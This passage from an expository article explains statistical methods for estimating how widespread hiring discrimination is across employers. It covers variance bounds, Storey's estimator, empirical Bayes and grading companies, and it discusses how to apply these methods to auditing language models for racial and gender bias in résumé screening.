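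The standard deviations are more than twice the averages, which suggests that a few employers discriminate heavily and many barely do. The last column gives minimums because many distributions would produce the same pattern of callbacks. A computer search finds the distribution with the fewest discriminating jobs. The 17% covers only discrimination against Black applicants. The search also found some discrimination against White applicants in that experiment, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

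These estimates change what an individual employer's response means. Among jobs with two callbacks, the probability that a job that called only the two White applicants discriminates is

1 − (share that don't discriminate) × (1/6) / (share that called both White applicants)

In the Bertrand and Mullainathan data, discrimination affected at least 44% of jobs with two callbacks. Kline and Walters put the probability of discrimination at 72% or more when both callbacks went to White applicants, which implies that about a third of the jobs with two callbacks fit this pattern (1 − 0.56 × 0.167 / 0.333 = 0.72). In the Nunley data, the probability for the same pattern is at least 85%. The p-value is 0.17 in both cases because its calculation doesn't use data on other employers.

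The 85% lower bound is less certain than "at least" suggests, because the researchers estimated it from a sample. They also fitted a simpler model to the Nunley data. In that model, 17% of jobs discriminate, all to the same degree, and the figure for the same response is 62%.

Under the simpler model, a regulator who sent two applications from each group and required 80% certainty that an employer discriminates would flag almost nobody. An ordinary test at the 1% level would flag more employers, but most of them would be innocent. With five applications from each group, the 80% rule would catch about 7.5% of discriminating jobs and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, it would correctly flag about 13 of the 170 that discriminate and wrongly flag one or two. Sending stronger Black applications and weaker White ones would raise the detection rate to almost 10%.

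### Large US employers

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) collected much more data on each employer. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each of 108 companies, usually sending four White and four Black applications per job. Employers contacted White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Gao and colleagues cite a smaller gap of 1.6 points from the same experiment.

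After the correction for chance, the racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. For gender, the average gap was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points. The researchers could reject both the hypothesis that no company discriminated against men and the hypothesis that none discriminated against women, so an audit that reported only the average gap would have missed discrimination in both directions.

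Comparing different waves of applications provided a check on the estimated spread. Chance errors in one wave are unrelated to those in another, so the covariance between a company's gaps in separate waves reflects only lasting differences between companies. This method gave a standard deviation of 1.7 points for race, close to the original estimate of 1.9.

Assuming that companies' gaps follow a bell curve can shrink the largest ones too much. The company with the largest racial gap had an observed gap of 9.5 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The standard shrinkage formula, which assumes a bell curve, would reduce that to about 5.5 points. Kline and colleagues instead estimated the shape of the distribution from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. They found a long tail of companies that discriminated heavily, so their estimate for this company was 8.4 points.

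### How many tests have a gap

The average and the spread together set a minimum for how common the bias is. If only a few tests have a gap, those gaps must be large to produce the average, and a few large gaps among many zeros make the spread large too. Kline and colleagues use this bound:

share with a gap ≥ (average gap)² / [(average gap)² + τ²]

Across individual jobs, the average gap was 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 7.3, so at least 7% of jobs discriminated. For the 27 tests, with an average gap of 2 points and a standard deviation (τ) of 1.5, at least 64% have a gap. This lower bound is much less useful when gaps have opposite signs, because they offset each other and the average can be small even if gaps are common.

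John Storey proposed another method in 2002, which uses the large p-values. When a test has no true gap, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Tests with a real gap mostly have small p-values, so those above some cut-off λ come mainly from tests without one. The estimated share of tests with no gap is

(number of p-values above λ) / [(1 − λ) × number of tests]

Kline and colleagues used one-sided tests and a λ of 0.55. Their estimate that 39% of companies did not discriminate corresponds to 19 of the 108 companies having p-values above 0.55, since 19 / (0.45 × 108) = 0.39. This is an upper limit, because some companies that discriminate will also have large p-values. The estimated share that discriminated against Black applicants is therefore at least 61%, though sampling error means the true share could be as low as 40%. Only 31 companies, or 29%, had p-values below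 0.05.

The estimate also makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure more powerful, because that procedure calculates the expected number of false positives as if no company discriminated. With the false discovery rate limited to 5%, the unadjusted procedure would flag 15 companies. Multiplying the expected number of false positives by 0.39 raises the number flagged to 23, of which about one should be a false positive.

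Storey's estimate depends less on the number of pairs than the share of significant tests does, but it still depends on it. The table shows what to expect from 27 independent tests with a 2-point gap in each, using two-sided p-values and a λ of 0.5:

| Pairs per test | Significant tests | Tests with a gap, Storey's estimate | Pooled gap, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 26% | 53% | 1.4 to 2.6 |
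| 500 | 46% | 78% | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 1,140 | 80% | 97% | 1.7 to 2.3 |

The correct value in the third column is 100% in every row. Only the pooled gap stays centred on the true value, and its interval narrows as the sample grows. Exact McNemar tests with few discordant pairs would make Storey's estimate worse, because many of their p-values are exactly 1.

### Grading employers

Publishing a gap for each employer or model encourages readers to rank them. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) graded 97 named companies for racial bias. They gave ranking two companies in the wrong order four times the weight of ranking them correctly. For a single pair, this means giving different grades only if the probability that the one with the worse grade discriminates more is above 80%.

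With up to 1,000 applications per company, Kline and colleagues could sort companies into only three grades. The racial gap averaged 24% of the contact rate at the two companies with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best, and the researchers expected 3.9% of all pairs of companies to be in the wrong order. When they also used each company's industry, they could assign four grades, with nine companies in the worst, but the expected share of misordered pairs rose to 5.6%. Ranking 14 language models individually is probably more precise than the data support, unless the differences between models are large compared with their standard errors.

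### Applying these methods to AI audits

An AI audit typically has a few dozen related tests, whereas Kline and Walters had thousands of jobs whose callbacks they could treat as independent. Storey's estimate of the share of tests with no gap is very noisy with only a few dozen tests. If a system is fair and an auditor runs 27 independent tests, the estimate has a standard error of 19 percentage points. Overlap between the tests usually makes it noisier.

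Using the same names in every test also makes the pooled gap less precise than it appears. Suppose all 27 tests use the same ten names per group, and the names' yes-rates vary within each group with a standard deviation of 1 point. This adds the same error to every test, typically 0.45 points, and averaging the tests doesn't reduce it. The interval for the pooled gap should then be 1.0 to 3.0 points instead of 1.6 to 2.4. The heterogeneity test can't detect the problem, because the error shifts every gap by the same amount. If the auditor draws ten new names per group for each test, the name errors average out and the interval is again about 1.6 to 2.4.

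Related models cause a similar problem, because three models built on the same base, like those Wilson and Caliskan tested, provide almost no evidence of how much models in general differ. The auditor should pool results across occupations within each model and report each model separately.

The method for very small tests works better in AI audits if the auditor treats each job posting as an employer. Gao and colleagues had 6,006 postings with four pairs each, enough in principle to estimate how the gap varies between postings. The method requires callbacks to be independent once the employer's two callback probabilities are known, so repeated calls at temperature zero don't count as extra applications. Kline and Walters couldn't send hundreds of applications to one human employer without overwhelming it, but an auditor can run hundreds of different names and résumés through a language model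 for a single posting, and so measure the gap there directly rather than estimate only a minimum.

The comparison between waves may be the most useful technique to borrow. The auditor splits the names in half, estimates each occupation's gap with each half, and calculates the covariance between the two sets of gaps. If occupations differ in the same way with both halves, a few unusual names are unlikely to be the cause.

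*Bias in the Tails* examined nearly a million AI-written résumé summaries and found tiny average differences between eight race and gender groups, at most 0.71 words or punctuation marks in length and about 0.01 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Several were statistically significant only because the sample was so large. It also found that the same résumé could receive noticeably different evaluative wording under different names, with no group consistently better off. Repeating the comparison with new names from the same groups would show whether a résumé that fared worse under a Black name does so again. If it did, that would suggest a racial gap that varies between résumés.
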